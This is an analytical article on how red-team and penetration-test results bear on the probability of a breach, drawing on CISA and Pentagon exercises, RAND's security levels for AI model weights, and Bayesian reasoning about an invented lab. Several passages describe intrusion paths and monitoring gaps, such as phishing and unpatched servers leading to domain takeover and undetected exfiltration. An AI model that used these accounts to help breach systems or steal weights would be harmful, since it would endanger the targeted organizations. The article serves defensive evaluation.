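# What Red-Team and Penetration Tests Show About the Probability of a Breach

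## What does a red-team exercise test, and what is a breach probability?

Organizations that hold something worth stealing often hire people to attack their computer networks. The hired attackers look for a way in, go after whatever the organization most wants to protect, and report how far they got. Banks, government agencies, water utilities and AI companies all commission such tests, and EU law requires some financial firms to undergo them. Security staff use the results mainly as a list of repairs. Managers and regulators often also want to use them to judge how likely a real attacker would be to succeed. Whether a test provides statistical evidence for that judgement depends on which kind of test it was and which probability the reader has in mind.

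### Scans, penetration tests and red-team exercises

A vulnerability scan, the most automated check, uses software to compare the machines on a network with a catalogue of known weaknesses and list possible matches, some of which turn out to be harmless. NIST (2008), the US standards institute, classes scanning as a technique for finding potential weaknesses and penetration testing as one for confirming that a weakness exists.

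A penetration test is an authorized attack that looks for exploitable weaknesses in a named set of systems, usually with the defenders' knowledge. The testers don't need to hide, because the defenders aren't being tested. SpecterOps, a testing firm, explains in *How We Think about Red Teaming* (2026) that it leaves evasion out of penetration tests to find weaknesses more efficiently. *CHECK penetration testing*, from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, compares a test to visiting the doctor to check for high blood pressure while there is still time to treat it.

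A red-team exercise is an authorized attack that pursues an objective, such as copying a protected file, while trying to avoid detection. The definition in NIST's *red team exercise* covers the organization as well as its systems, so the exercise also tests the people who read the alerts. The European Central Bank's *TIBER-EU Framework* (2025), a rulebook for red-team tests on financial firms' live systems, goes beyond penetration tests because they often examine one system in isolation and leave out the full course of a targeted attack. But a red team that has found one way in has little reason to look for others, so it will usually find fewer weaknesses than a penetration test of the same length.

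Adversary emulation is a red-team exercise that copies the known methods of a particular kind of attacker. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) ran one against a large federal agency in 2023. It was a no-notice test, so the defenders on duty did not know about it. For about five months the team imitated a sophisticated state attacker. Once it had reached its first goals, it switched to a wider and often cruder set of methods to see what would attract attention. The defenders never detected the team in that phase.

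The industry does not consistently follow these definitions. SpecterOps complains that "red team" has become a catch-all that some vendors use for ordinary penetration tests. Knowles, Baron and McGarr, in *The Simulated Security Assessment Ecosystem*, found clients receiving "ambiguous and inconsistent services". A reader therefore can't rely on a report's label alone, and has to find out what the team was trying to achieve and whether the defenders knew about the test.

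### One exercise, from request to report

CISA's *Enhancing Cyber Resilience*, a November 2024 advisory, describes an exercise of about three months that a critical infrastructure operator requested. Before such an exercise starts, both sides agree on the rules of engagement, which set limits on targets, methods and dates, and the conditions for stopping. NIST's *Rules of Engagement (ROE)* defines these rules as also giving the team authority to act without asking permission at each step, which makes the work legal. The organization names trusted agents, the few people inside who know about the test and can stop it (the ECB calls them the control team). The goal of CISA's team was to get into the operator's "sensitive business systems", and the trusted agents supplied the network addresses.

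The team began with no inside knowledge. It sent tailored emails to 13 employees, one of whom ran two malicious files, but a security control unknown to the team stopped both. The team then searched from outside and found an unpatched service and a web shell, a small program that lets a remote user run commands on a server. An earlier security test had apparently left the web shell there. The team got in through the web shell and promptly reported both problems because a criminal could have exploited them too. About two weeks later, it controlled one of the servers that decide who may log in to the organization's Windows machines.

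The report prompted the defenders, who now had official notice of the flaw, to hunt for the red team. Over several weeks they cut the team back until it held only four machines. Eventually the red team and the trusted agents agreed that the defenders would keep reporting what they saw but stop blocking it, so that the exercise could continue. The team reached some of the sensitive systems, including administrators' workstations, but never found a path to the network with the industrial equipment, which was also on the target list.

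The attack succeeded against some of the business systems, but the defence held on the industrial network. The safety notice helped the defenders and the order to stand down helped the attackers, and a real intrusion would include neither. Counting such an exercise as evidence requires fixing the objective beforehand and recording when anyone changes the conditions. A convenient unit for counting is the campaign, which is one sustained attempt by one team on one objective. It has two possible outcomes, "the attack succeeded" or "the defence held". These labels are clearer than "pass" and "fail", since either side can pass. The ECB declines to give a verdict and treats its tests as a way for firms to learn.

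The client receives a mostly narrative account at the end. A SpecterOps report traces the attacker's path with a timeline and identifies root causes. Under the European framework, as the ECB describes it, a report from the defenders and a repair plan follow. The ECB expects about three years between tests, so a bank on that schedule collects three or four results in a decade, and its network will change a good deal in that time.

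### Why model weights are a special case

An AI lab's most important file holds its model's weights, the numbers acquired in training that encode what the model can do. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the US research organization RAND, cites training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief who copies the weights avoids that expense and needs only computing power and knowledge of the model's structure to run it. The thief may be able to work out the structure from the weights.

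A lab cannot recall stolen model weights, whereas a bank can often reverse a fraudulent transfer and a company can reset a stolen password. The stolen copy also runs without the lab's restrictions or monitoring. RAND knows of one leading model, and perhaps a second, whose weights leaked permanently. Because the first theft is irreversible and a second theft of the same weights adds comparatively little damage, the chance of at least one theft is a much better measure of the risk than the average number of intrusions per year.

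Tests of whether an attacker can steal weights are fairly easy to score, because the file either left the network or did not. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later study, contrasts weights with research ideas, which have no single file to guard and which someone can pass on in a short conversation.

### From one campaign to a breach

Two probabilities are easy to confuse here. The success probability, p, is the chance that one campaign by a stated kind of attacker reaches its objective. The breach probability, P, is the chance that at least one real campaign succeeds within a stated period. What connects them is n, the number of real campaigns in that period. Each campaign leaves the defence standing with probability 1 − p. If the campaigns are independent, all n of them fail with probability (1 − p)^n, and so

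P = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If each attempt has a 20% chance of success (p = 0.2) and there are three attempts (n = 3), the chance that all three fail is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.512. The probability P that at least one attempt steals the weights is therefore about 49%. With ten attempts, P rises to 89%. RAND likewise warns that its estimates of how feasible various attacks are describe a single operation, and that many attempts raise the overall chance of success.

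A test can help estimate p for the kind of attacker it imitates, but it can't estimate n. A red team attacks because someone hired it, whereas the number of criminals or governments that try in the same year depends on what the model is worth to them and what else they could be doing. A better-defended lab can therefore be more likely to be breached if it faces more campaigns. A lab with p = 0.05 that faces 20 campaigns has a breach probability of 64%, compared with 49% for the more weakly defended lab that faces three. It is also hard to count n afterwards. Many national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the highly resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public.

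The formula also assumes that attempts are independent. Suppose all three attackers rely on the same flaw, which the lab has with probability 0.2 and which lets in everyone who tries. Then they all succeed or all fail, and P is 20% instead of 49%. If later attackers learn from earlier failures, p rises with each attempt and the formula underestimates P. The formula also needs another factor for each additional kind of attacker. With criminals (p₁, n₁) and states (p₂, n₂), P = 1 − (1 − p₁)^n₁ × (1 − p₂)^n₂, and an exercise that imitates criminals helps estimate only p₁.

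"A 20% chance of a breach" means very little unless we specify the attacker, the asset, the period and the conditions. People most easily forget the conditions. For example, an assumed-breach test starts with access already granted inside the network. SpecterOps begins its red-team engagements this way because it expects intruders to get in eventually and thinks what they can do next matters more. This approach is reasonable, but it measures the chance of reaching the objective *given* entry. If an attacker gets in with probability 0.3 and, once inside, reaches the objective with probability 0.6, the whole campaign succeeds with probability 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18.

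*CISA Red Team Fully Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs* (Paganini, 2026) describes how CISA attacked two organizations with comparable techniques and took full control of the Windows domain at both. Nobody noticed at one organization, but defenders at the other spotted the first attempts, isolated the affected machines and forced the team to continue from an assumed breach. A table of results could list both as full compromises, even though the second organization had stopped the first attempts.

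### How a result counts as evidence

*About Penetration Testing* (2007), by the computer scientist Matt Bishop, is a good early statement of what testers can claim. It treats red teaming and penetration testing as names for the same thing. Testing can show that flaws are present but never that they are absent. Bishop says testers can claim at most that the specific flaws they looked for and failed to find are not there. Even that is slightly too strong, since testers can look for a flaw and miss it. But Bishop's warning is about proof. A campaign in which the defence held may still make a low breach probability more believable, and the question is how much more.

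The likelihood ratio measures how strongly a result supports one hypothesis over another. It is the probability of the result if the first hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the second is true. Suppose someone in a windowless office wonders whether it is raining, and a colleague walks in with an umbrella. The colleague carries one on 80% of wet days and 20% of dry days, so the likelihood ratio is 4 in favour of rain. If the odds of rain beforehand were 1 to 4 (a 20% chance), multiplying by 4 makes them even, or 50%. If the colleague carried an umbrella every day, the ratio would be 1 and seeing it would leave the odds unchanged. With a red-team result, the rival hypotheses are values of p, say 0.05 and 0.5, and the ratio compares how probable the result is under each.

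### Grades of attacker and levels of security

Describing an attacker's capability requires a scale, and the usual one for model weights comes from RAND. RAND grades attackers by operational capacity, from OC1 to OC5, and defines five security levels, SL1 to SL5, by the attackers a system at each level should stop.

| Level | What the system should do | Attackers in the matching grade |
|---|---|---|
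| SL1 | Likely stop amateurs | OC1: hobbyists, and skilled hackers whose attacks have no particular target |
| SL2 | Likely stop most opportunistic professionals | OC2: individual professionals, and capable groups making a low-priority attempt |
| SL3 | Likely stop crime syndicates and insiders | OC3: leading criminal groups, industrial spies, disgruntled employees |
| SL4 | Likely stop most standard operations by leading cyber institutions | OC4: many state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies |
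| SL5 | Have a plausible claim to stopping most top-priority operations by the very best | OC5: the handful of operations that the most capable states put first |

The grades apply to operations, so the same government can be behind both an OC4 attack and an OC5 attack, depending on how high a priority it gives each one. Each grade includes the capacities of the grades below it.

RAND puts no number on "likely". A lab with p = 0.3 against crime syndicates and a lab with p = 0.03 could both claim SL3 without misusing the word. The 2024 definition of SL5, the highest level, drops "likely" and requires only a system that "could plausibly be claimed to thwart" the attackers. RAND judged SL5 out of reach at the time, but it remains a working target. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) keeps the word "plausibly" in its definition.

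For each level, RAND also listed the measures it estimated to be the minimum. The experts it interviewed largely agreed on the lists for the lower levels but disagreed sharply about the higher ones. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. Showing that a system has the listed measures therefore doesn't show that it would stop the attackers, and p concerns only whether it would stop them.

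### An invented lab

A hypothetical lab called Merrow has trained one frontier model and keeps the weights on its own servers. It hires one outside red team for a single four-week exercise, which amounts to four team-weeks of effort. The team is to imitate an OC3 criminal group, starting from the internet with no access granted. Its objective is to copy out a decoy file that Merrow has made the same size as the weights and protected in the same way.

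The rules of engagement forbid physical entry, bribery, threats, attacks on suppliers and anything that would interrupt service to customers. Three trusted agents know about the exercise, but the defenders on duty do not. The campaign stops when the file leaves the network, the four weeks run out, or a trusted agent calls a halt.

Merrow's board wants to know the chance that anyone will steal the weights in the next twelve months. "Anyone" includes states and disgruntled employees. Such employees also belong to OC3, but the red team is not imitating them. Nobody at Merrow knows how many real campaigns will occur in that time, and after the fourth week the board will have the outcome of one simulated campaign.

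## How often do red teams succeed, by the published record?

Two US government bodies report that simulated attacks often succeed, but neither publishes the share of campaigns in which the attack succeeded. CISA assesses civilian organizations and releases statistics by year, including a percentage that is easy to mistake for that share. The Pentagon's test office reports on red teams that attack military networks during exercises.

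### CISA's yearly assessments

CISA's statistics come from its Risk and Vulnerability Assessments, which resemble penetration tests more than red-team exercises. Assessors work both remotely and on site, and try to get past the organization's defences with known methods. The organization then receives the findings, the path the assessors took and a list of recommended repairs, as CISA (2024) explains in its analysis for fiscal year 2023. (US fiscal years end on 30 September, so FY2023 began in October 2022.)

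CISA has published results from its risk and vulnerability assessments since FY2019. Security Magazine's *CISA releases FY2019 Risk Vulnerability Assessment Infographic* (2020) describes an analysis of "44 of its" assessments from that year, which may not be all of them. Vumetric's *CISA Releases Analysis of 2020 Risk and Vulnerability Assessments* (2021) gives 37 for FY2020. CISA (2022) counted 112 for FY2021, CISA (2023) counted 121 for FY2022, and CISA announced 143 for FY2023. In July 2025, FY2023 was still the latest edition listed on CISA's web page *Risk and Vulnerability Assessments*.

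The assessed organizations are federal civilian agencies, operators of critical infrastructure that CISA considers high priority, and some state, local and tribal bodies. The FY2023 total also includes ports and other maritime organizations that the Coast Guard assessed. Organizations write to CISA to schedule an assessment, and none are selected at random.

### What the 41% measures

The figure journalists quoted most from the FY2023 results is 41.28%. CISA's infographic, *FY23 Risk and Vulnerability Assessments (RVA) Results*, lists it for "valid accounts", which means getting in with a real username and password, such as a default or stolen one. CISA explains that each percentage is the "success rate for that technique across 145 RVA assessments", though the announcement gives the number as 143. Taken literally, the figure means that assessors logged in with valid accounts at about 60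 of the 145 organizations.

The chart's percentages cannot be the shares of assessments in which each technique succeeded. Of 145 assessments, 59 is 40.69% and 60 is 41.38%, so no share can fall between those figures. A total of 143 doesn't work either, because the chart's smallest percentage, 0.31%, would be less than half of one assessment. Success rates for different techniques also need not add up to 100%, because assessors might get into one organization in four ways and into another in none. Yet the percentages for getting in add up to 100.01%, and those for keeping access once inside add up to exactly 100%.

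So the percentages are shares of the successes that the assessors recorded. We can work out the number of successes by finding the smallest total for which every percentage gives a whole number of successes. For getting in, that total is 327.

| Way in | Published share | Implied number of successes |
|---|---|---|
| Valid accounts | 41.28% | 135 |
| Phishing email with a link | 26.30% | 86 |
| Guessing or cracking passwords | 9.48% | 31 |
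| Three techniques with shares between 4.89% and 6.42% | 17.43% | 57 |
| Remote-access services | 2.75% | 9 |
| Five rare techniques | 2.77% | 9 |
| Total | 100.01% | 327 |

The assessments averaged more than two successes each, so the share of organizations where valid accounts worked could be much higher than 41%. If each of the 135 successes with valid accounts came from a different organization, the share would be 93%. It could also be lower if assessors recorded several such successes at the same organization. The infographic also omits how many organizations kept the assessors out and how many attempts failed, so it can't be used to calculate a probability of success.

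The same calculation gives 123 recorded successes for copying data out of the network, the step that matters most for model weights. That is about 38% of 327, but the figure isn't a reliable estimate of how often intruders would succeed at this step, because assessors may often not have tried it. An assessment can find plenty to repair without copying any data out.

Reporters mostly understood that the 41% was a share of successes, but they did not always describe it that way. Federal News Network's *CISA review* correctly says that valid accounts were behind 41.28% of the cases where teams gained access, but three sentences later it says password cracking had "a 9.48% success rate". Cybersecurity Dive also reports a share of successful intrusions, but writes about them as if criminals or foreign governments had carried them out. It then calls it a "silver lining" that valid accounts had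 made up more than half of the total a year earlier.

A method's share of successful entries can fall even as security gets worse. Suppose assessors get in 100 times in one year, 54 of them with valid accounts. The next year they again get in 54 times with valid accounts, but other methods work 76 times instead of 46. The share for valid accounts drops from 54% to about 42%, even though valid accounts worked just as often and assessors got in 30 more times overall.

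The assessments show fairly well which weaknesses are common. CISA found that its assessors had most success with ordinary methods such as phishing and default passwords, and that organizations in different sectors often had the same vulnerabilities. Chris Hilde, a CISA official, told Federal News Network that teams sometimes planned to use a state attacker's methods but then got in by phishing. In Hilde's view, a real attacker could probably do whatever the assessors could. That inference is reasonable when the assessors succeed, but their failure doesn't show that a real attacker would also fail.

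### SILENTSHIELD and the advisories

CISA also runs longer exercises that fit the definition of red teaming, and it has published detailed accounts of a few of them as advisories. The no-notice exercise against a large federal agency in 2023 was part of a series called SILENTSHIELD. The law lets CISA look for weaknesses in federal agencies' systems without asking or warning them, so SILENTSHIELD exercises don't depend on an agency volunteering. The red team attacked in secret for the first five of about eight months, then worked openly with the defenders to improve their detection.

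The team set out to take control of the agency's Windows domain and to find routes from there into other organizations' networks. It first got in through an unpatched web server, which gave it months of access to sensitive systems in one part of the network, but it lacked the passwords to cross into the Windows part. While it was stuck, it sent phishing emails to employees who regularly dealt with the public. One of them opened the attachment or link, and the team used that person's workstation to gain full control of the domain, including the agency's most sensitive servers. It then used the agency's connections to get into a machine at another federal organization.

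The attack achieved both objectives. But if the rules of engagement had banned phishing, the same team might have spent five months inside the agency and still been recorded as failing to take over the Windows domain.

Although CISA found that the defenders never detected the red team, the tested agency's security software caught and quarantined several of the team's tools, including the first phishing payload. Staff did not always look at the software's alerts. System administrators also noticed strange traffic and spent weeks investigating it without telling the security operations centre, which was responsible for responding to attacks. The red team could see the administrators at work and moved its tools elsewhere. A fault in one of those tools also sent out 8 gigabytes of data in an afternoon, and the agency's monitoring did not flag it as unusual.

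"Undetected" here means that nobody responsible for stopping the intrusion recognized it as one. A scorer who counted any alert as a detection would have recorded the intrusion as detected. After five months, the team identified itself to the security operations centre, which had not asked about any of its activity. Five months is therefore a minimum for how long the team could have stayed.

The agency's defenders had become used to catching internal red teams that relied on particular methods in earlier tests, and CISA concluded that a team with different methods got past nearly all of their detection. Someone who had seen only the internal results might have thought the agency was good at spotting intruders.

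The team also warned the federal agency's trusted agents about the unpatched web server, but the agency took more than two weeks to install the available patch and did not thoroughly investigate the affected servers. At the infrastructure operator in the November 2024 advisory, a similar warning led to the hunt that removed most of the red team's access.

The operator still lost control of its Windows domain, as did both organizations in Paganini's account. With the federal agency, that makes four out of four. A remark in the 2024 advisory suggests that these were not freak results. CISA writes there that getting into Active Directory, the system that controls logins on most Windows networks, is "not unusual for most of CISA's Red Team engagements". What it finds rare is defenders who can secure and monitor that system quickly and effectively. This is about as close as CISA comes to publishing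 a success rate for its red teams, and it has no number in it. (If nearly every organization loses its domain, losing it also reveals little about how one organization compares with another.)

### The Pentagon's red teams

The longest public series of red-team results comes from the Pentagon's test office, the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E). Since FY2003 it has run a programme, ordered by Congress, to assess how military missions hold up under cyberattack. DOT&E pays for red teams to play the enemy during large exercises. They attack the networks of the armed services and of the combatant commands, the headquarters that direct US forces in a region or for a function such as transport. DOT&E's *FY20 Cybersecurity* puts the cost of each assessment at $400,000 to $800,000, on top of the $8 million to $18 million that a large exercise typically costs.

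DOT&E reports that the programme held 54 events in FY2018. DOT&E's *FY19 Cybersecurity* lists 38, plus six long-running operations in which red teams stayed on a network between exercises. The pandemic cut the number of events to 27 in FY2020, but the six long-running operations continued. The programme carried out 45 assessments in FY2021, 49 in FY2022 and more than 70 in FY2025.

These totals are not counts of campaigns. At least eight of the 54 events in FY2018 were held to share solutions to problems that earlier assessments had found, and four were cooperative searches for vulnerabilities. At least ten of the 54 took place at Indo-Pacific Command alone. DOT&E's counts also vary slightly. It reported 38 events and six operations for FY2019, or 44 in all, but a year later it gave the FY2019 total as 46.

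DOT&E describes its red-team results in words and doesn't give percentages. In FY2018 it reported a growing number of cases in which red teams had "greater difficulty" getting in or keeping access. But a year later it reported very few cases where defenders quickly detected an intrusion and responded effectively. DOT&E's *Cyber Assessment Program* for FY2021 highlights networks where well-trained people actively defended a "Zero Trust" design, which keeps checking users and devices even after they are inside. Red teams found it hard to disrupt important missions on those networks.

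DOT&E's *Cyber Assessment Program (CAP)* for FY2022 comes closest of these reports to describing a clear defensive success. At two or more commands, red teams could not get into the headquarters network, or could not move around in it when given access. But it also notes that red teams "routinely breach network perimeters". Both statements can be true, since the programme covers many more networks than those headquarters' own.

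In FY2023 DOT&E assessed nine commands and four services. Its *Cyber Assessment Program (CAP)* for that year reports that outer defences were effective at most of them, and that defenders stopped the red team short of its objectives in more events than before. Once a team was inside, however, it was "generally successful".

A red team's probability of success depends on whether it starts outside the network or already has access. Suppose a team gets past the outer defences 30% of the time and, once inside, reaches its objective 90% of the time. It then succeeds in 27% of campaigns that start from outside. But the teams that stay on military networks for long periods hand over their access to the teams that attack during an exercise. In an exercise that starts with this access, the success rate would be 90%, so a public summary that mixes both kinds of exercise could report almost any number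 between 27% and 90%.

The latest report adds that red teams "are finding it harder to gain and retain access". This doesn't establish that military networks have recently become safer, because DOT&E made almost the same observation in FY2018 and neither report gives a number. The wording would fit a drop in red teams' success rate over those seven years from 95% to 90%, or from 90% to 40%.

It is also unclear how much of the difficulty comes from better defence, because weaker red teams would also find it harder to gain access. In FY2018 the Army's red team took part in more than 200 events and needed more time than before in a growing number of them. DOT&E attributed this partly to improved defences and partly to too little time to prepare the attacks. Experienced operators were leaving for better-paid jobs that year, and in FY2023 DOT&E again reported that the teams had lost many of their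 most skilled people. In FY2025 it was still asking for more resources for the teams.

Classified records probably contain the data needed to work out how often red teams succeed. DOT&E wrote a classified report on every command and service it assessed in FY2023, covering how the team planned and carried out the attack and what it found. Commands also received classified results in FY2025. The secrecy is understandable because the results describe how to break into working military networks, but outsiders have only words such as "routinely" and "generally" to indicate how often the attacks succeed.

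### Why the record gives no national rate or trend

The 143 organizations in CISA's data are not a random sample, and this is a bigger problem than the sample's size. CISA warns readers not to treat the data as "a rigorous statistical representation" of the country's organizations, and gives the small sample as the reason. But if CISA had picked 143 organizations at random and recorded whether its assessors got into each, the result would be accurate to within about eight percentage points, which is good enough for most purposes.

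Suppose a country has 10,000 organizations of the kind CISA assesses, and the assessors got into all 143 that they tried. If those 143 were chosen at random, this would be strong evidence about the other organizations. If the assessors could get into only 97.9% of the 10,000, the chance of 143 successes in a row would be about 5% (0.979^143), and it would be smaller at any lower percentage. A statistician could therefore say with some confidence that the assessors could get into at least about 98% of the country's organizations.

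If the 143 volunteered, and nobody knows how volunteers differ from the rest, the same result shows only that assessors could get into those 143, or 1.43% of the total. Anywhere from none to all of the other 9,857 might be vulnerable too. Narrowing that range requires an assumption about who volunteers.

Even the direction of the error is hard to guess. An organization may ask for an assessment because its managers take security seriously, in which case it is probably better protected than average. Or it may ask because it has no security staff of its own and welcomes the government's help. CISA also favors high-priority operators, which may be better funded than others but may also have older equipment that is harder to replace.

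Success rates from different years are also hard to compare because the mix of organizations tested can change. Suppose red teams get into 80% of the water utilities and 40% of the federal agencies they test every year. In the first year they test 30 utilities and 10 agencies, and get into 28 of the 40, or 70%. In the second year they test 10 utilities and 30 agencies, and get into 20 of the 40, or 50%. The overall rate has fallen by 20 points, though no organization has become safer. CISA went from 37 assessments to 112 in a single year, and the mix of organizations very likely changed.

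The military series has a different problem, because DOT&E repeatedly assesses many of the same commands. Each assessment comes with recommendations, and DOT&E reports that commands almost always do better the next time. An improving record may therefore reflect the effect of repeated testing on those commands, and provide little evidence about networks that no red team has tested.

The results are also not independent. In FY2018, one red team's break-in at a command let a separate team attack a different command, because the two networks had a mutual trust relationship. Counting those as two successes would overstate the evidence, since a single weak network contributed to both.

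The four out of four above is weak evidence about the exercises that CISA has not described. CISA doesn't publish an account of every exercise. It picks cases that have lessons for others, and prepares its advisories in coordination with the organization it tested. Suppose it ran 40 exercises and the attack succeeded in 20. If it wrote up eight of the successes and one of the failures, a reader would count eight successes out of nine, or 89%, when the true rate was 50%. The actual bias may be smaller, and organizations whose defences held may well be more willing to have their story published, but a long intrusion gives the writers much more to explain.

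Later figures may also come from different testers. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump Administration Shakes Up CISA with Staff and Funding Cuts* reports that Christopher Chenoweth, a contract penetration tester for CISA, wrote in March 2025 that the government had ended the contracts of two of the agency's red teams, affecting more than 100 people in the first case. CISA replied that it had ended contracts to avoid duplicated work, had laid off none of its own employees, and was continuing its red-team exercises without interruption. If future assessments find fewer ways in, a change in testers could be one reason.

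Even a perfect national average for p would not give the national probability of a breach, because that also depends on how many real attackers try. The average would also not transfer easily to Merrow, which is neither a federal agency nor a utility. Merrow's red team has four weeks, while the SILENTSHIELD team had five months before it revealed itself. Merrow's team also has a narrower objective, to copy out a single closely guarded file. The published exercises mostly describe control of a Windows domain, and the infrastructure operator lost control of its domain without losing control of its industrial network. The board can reasonably expect a competent team to get a long way into Merrow's systems, but there is no public figure for how often such a team goes on to copy out a file like this.

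## Why does a successful attack say so little about how well protected an organization is?

Suppose a regulator sends a red team to each of 1,000 organizations, half of them strongly protected and half weakly protected. The attack succeeds against 98% of the weak organizations and 90% of the strong ones. (These percentages are hypothetical, but success rates this high would fit the published record.) That makes 490 successes against weak organizations and 450 against strong ones. If the regulator knows only that the attack succeeded against an organization, the chance that it is strong is 450 out of 940, or 48%, down from 50% before the test.

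The attack failed at the other 60 organizations. Of these, 50 are strong and 10 are weak, so an organization in this group has an 83% chance of being strong.

Bayes' rule, which multiplies the odds by the likelihood ratio, gives the same answers without the counting. The ratio for a strong organization against a weak one is 0.90/0.98 = 0.92 after a successful attack and 0.10/0.02 = 5 after a failed one. Because 0.92 is so close to 1, it would take 26 successful attacks in a row, in independent campaigns, to lower the chance that an organization is strong from 50% to below 10%.

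*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) makes the same point about attacks on AI models. A method that works 90% of the time against both safe and unsafe models provides no evidence about which kind the tester has. A high success rate may show that the attackers are skilled, but it helps classify the target only if the rate differs between safe and unsafe models.

### How much information a test provides

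Information theory measures what a test teaches in bits. If an organization is equally likely to be strong or weak, finding out for certain which it is provides one bit. If the chance that it is strong is x, the uncertainty that remains is

H(x) = −x log₂ x − (1 − x) log₂(1 − x)

This equals 1 when x is 0.5 and falls to 0 as x approaches 0 or 1. In the regulator's test, x is 0.479 after a successful attack, which leaves 0.999 bits of uncertainty, and 0.833 after a successful defence, which leaves 0.650 bits. Since 94% of the tests end in a successful attack, the average remaining uncertainty is 0.94 × 0.999 + 0.06 × 0.650 = 0.978 bits, so the test removes about 0.02 bits out of 1 on average.

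Now suppose the regulator makes the attackers' task harder, perhaps by choosing a more closely guarded file as the target, so that they succeed against 80% of weak organizations and 30% of strong ones.

| | Easier for attackers | Harder for attackers |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate against weak / strong organizations | 98% / 90% | 80% / 30% |
| Share of all tests in which the defence holds | 6% | 45% |
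| Chance of being strong after a success | 48% | 27% |
| Chance of being strong after the defence held | 83% | 78% |
| Average information | 0.02 bits | 0.19 bits |

The harder test provides almost nine times as much information. A failed attack is slightly weaker evidence of strong protection than it was in the easier test, but attacks fail much more often, and a successful attack now also provides some evidence of weakness. Three successful attacks in a row bring the chance that an organization is strong below 10%.

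A successful attack reveals little partly because the test is scored only as a success or a failure. One organization may lose the target file in two days without noticing, while another catches the red team twice and loses the file in the eleventh week, yet both tests count as successes for the attackers. A result with two possible values provides at most one bit of information on average, and at most 0.33 bits if one value occurs 94% of the time. Recording the time and effort each attack took may recover some of the lost information.

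### What exam-setters know about difficulty

Exam designers have long understood this problem. A question that all students or no students get right doesn't help rank them. *Optimum Level of Item Difficulty* (Lord, 1953) describes the accepted rule for an exam that only has to separate passes from failures. When students write their own answers, so that guessing helps little, a student exactly on the dividing line should have a 50% chance of getting each question right.

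*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) applies the same theory to AI models. It uses a standard formula in which a question's information is proportional to P(1 − P), where P is the chance of passing it. That product is 0.25 at P = 0.5 but only 0.06 at P = 0.94. The researchers removed questions on which every model had the same result. For several sets of safety questions, about ten well-chosen ones were enough to estimate a model's full score, at 1% to 3% of the usual cost. The method is adaptive, so each answer determines how hard the next question should be. A regulator could do something similar by starting with a short attack from outside and giving the next team more time or access only if the defence holds.

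Lord also argues that a test meant to identify the best-protected 10% of labs should give a lab exactly on the dividing line an even chance of holding out. Because the test has to work near that line, Lord warns regulators against designing it so that the defence holds at 10% of all labs. A lab that only just deserves RAND's SL3 should already stop most attacks by OC3 criminals, so a team somewhat stronger than OC3 might be better at telling it apart from a lab that falls just short.

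An easy attack can still be worth including in a test. Banning phishing would make the results vary more, but the success rate would then describe an attacker who never sends a phishing email. The University of Washington's *Understanding Item Analyses*, a guide for teachers, points out that an exam often needs some very easy or very hard questions to cover the course. Similarly, if criminals use an attack that works almost everywhere, an organization needs to know whether it works against its own defenses.

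### Why red teams usually succeed

An attacker needs only one open route. Suppose an organization has 40 possible routes to its important files, and the red team will find any that is open. Each route is independently open with probability 10% at a weak organization and 5% at a strong one. The chance that at least one is open, and the attack succeeds, is 1 − 0.9⁴⁰, or about 98.5%, at the weak organization and 1 − 0.95⁴⁰, or about 87%, at the strong one. The strong organization has half as many open routes on average (two instead of four), but the attack succeeds against it almost as often.

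Red teams also keep trying, which raises their chance of getting in. The ECB requires at least 12 weeks of active testing, and expects testers who meet an obstacle to look for another way to the objective, as an advanced attacker would. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025) sets the same minimum in EU law, and explains that testers need enough time to go through every phase of an attack and reach the targets agreed beforehand. A team with a 30% chance of getting in each fortnight would have an 88% chance of getting in at least once over 12 weeks, if the fortnights are independent.

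Some tests grant the team access at the start. Under the European rules, the trusted agents can also give a team that gets stuck a "leg-up" later, such as a login or a description of the target system. The ECB allows this when time is short, but also when the organization "has been successful in protecting itself". Like access granted at the start, a leg-up raises the success rate.

Leg-ups are a sensible way to use expensive testers, and sometimes they help with something the team could have done itself. In mnemonic's *Leg-ups in TIBER testing*, a security firm recounts asking for the network addresses of an obscure application. It had insisted on searching for them first, so that the defenders had a fair chance to notice, and later realized it could have pieced most of them together with more time. The ECB requires a record of every leg-up, and anyone using the result as evidence should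 check that record for the point where the defences first stopped the testers.

Testers and clients often both hope the attack will succeed. Lang (2025), writing for the testing firm TrustedSec in *Measuring the Success of Your Adversary Simulations*, says that red teamers want to win and that "to a certain degree, the organization also wants them to win", because it can then correct what they find. Lang doesn't consider a thorough test a failure if the defence held. But clients often judge a report by the number or significance of its findings, according to Expel's *When red teams go off the rails, who's at fault?*. Expel, which sells security services, thinks this can lead red teams to report successes in places that real attackers rarely bother with.

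Infosecurity Magazine's *Why You Want to Fail a Red Team Exercise* argues that a red team that finds no problems isn't doing its job. That may be useful advice for hiring testers, and a team can find plenty of problems without reaching its objective. But if a client blames the testers whenever the defence holds, no result can count in the organization's favour.

### What a success does prove

There is a good case that a successful attack is more conclusive than a failed one. Herley (2016), in *Unfalsifiability of security claims*, applies reasoning like Bishop's to security in general. One break-in can refute the claim that a set of defences is sufficient, whereas a period without one may only mean that it hasn't happened yet. Herley, for example, had used a password of six lowercase letters at a large online retailer for fifteen years without incident.

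This does not contradict the regulator's example, in which a success hardly mattered and a defence that held mattered a good deal. Herley is asking whether an attack is possible, while the regulator is asking how one organization compares with others. Kaur shows how to quantify the evidence that an attack is possible. If testers would wrongly report a working attack with probability ε, a confirmed success multiplies the odds that the attack is possible by 1/ε, which is 100 when ε is 1%. The same success multiplied the odds that the regulator's organization was weak by only 1.09.

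If Merrow's head of security has told the board that no criminal group could copy out the weights, and the red team copies out the equally protected decoy, the claim is wrong. A claim that p is 0.05 is harder to refute, because about one campaign in 20 would succeed even if it were true. But a success is ten times as probable if p is 0.5, so if the board thought the two values equally likely beforehand, it should now give 0.05 a probability of only 9%. A success is therefore strong evidence against a very low p, but it barely helps the board tell 0.90 from 0.98, because it is almost equally probable under both.

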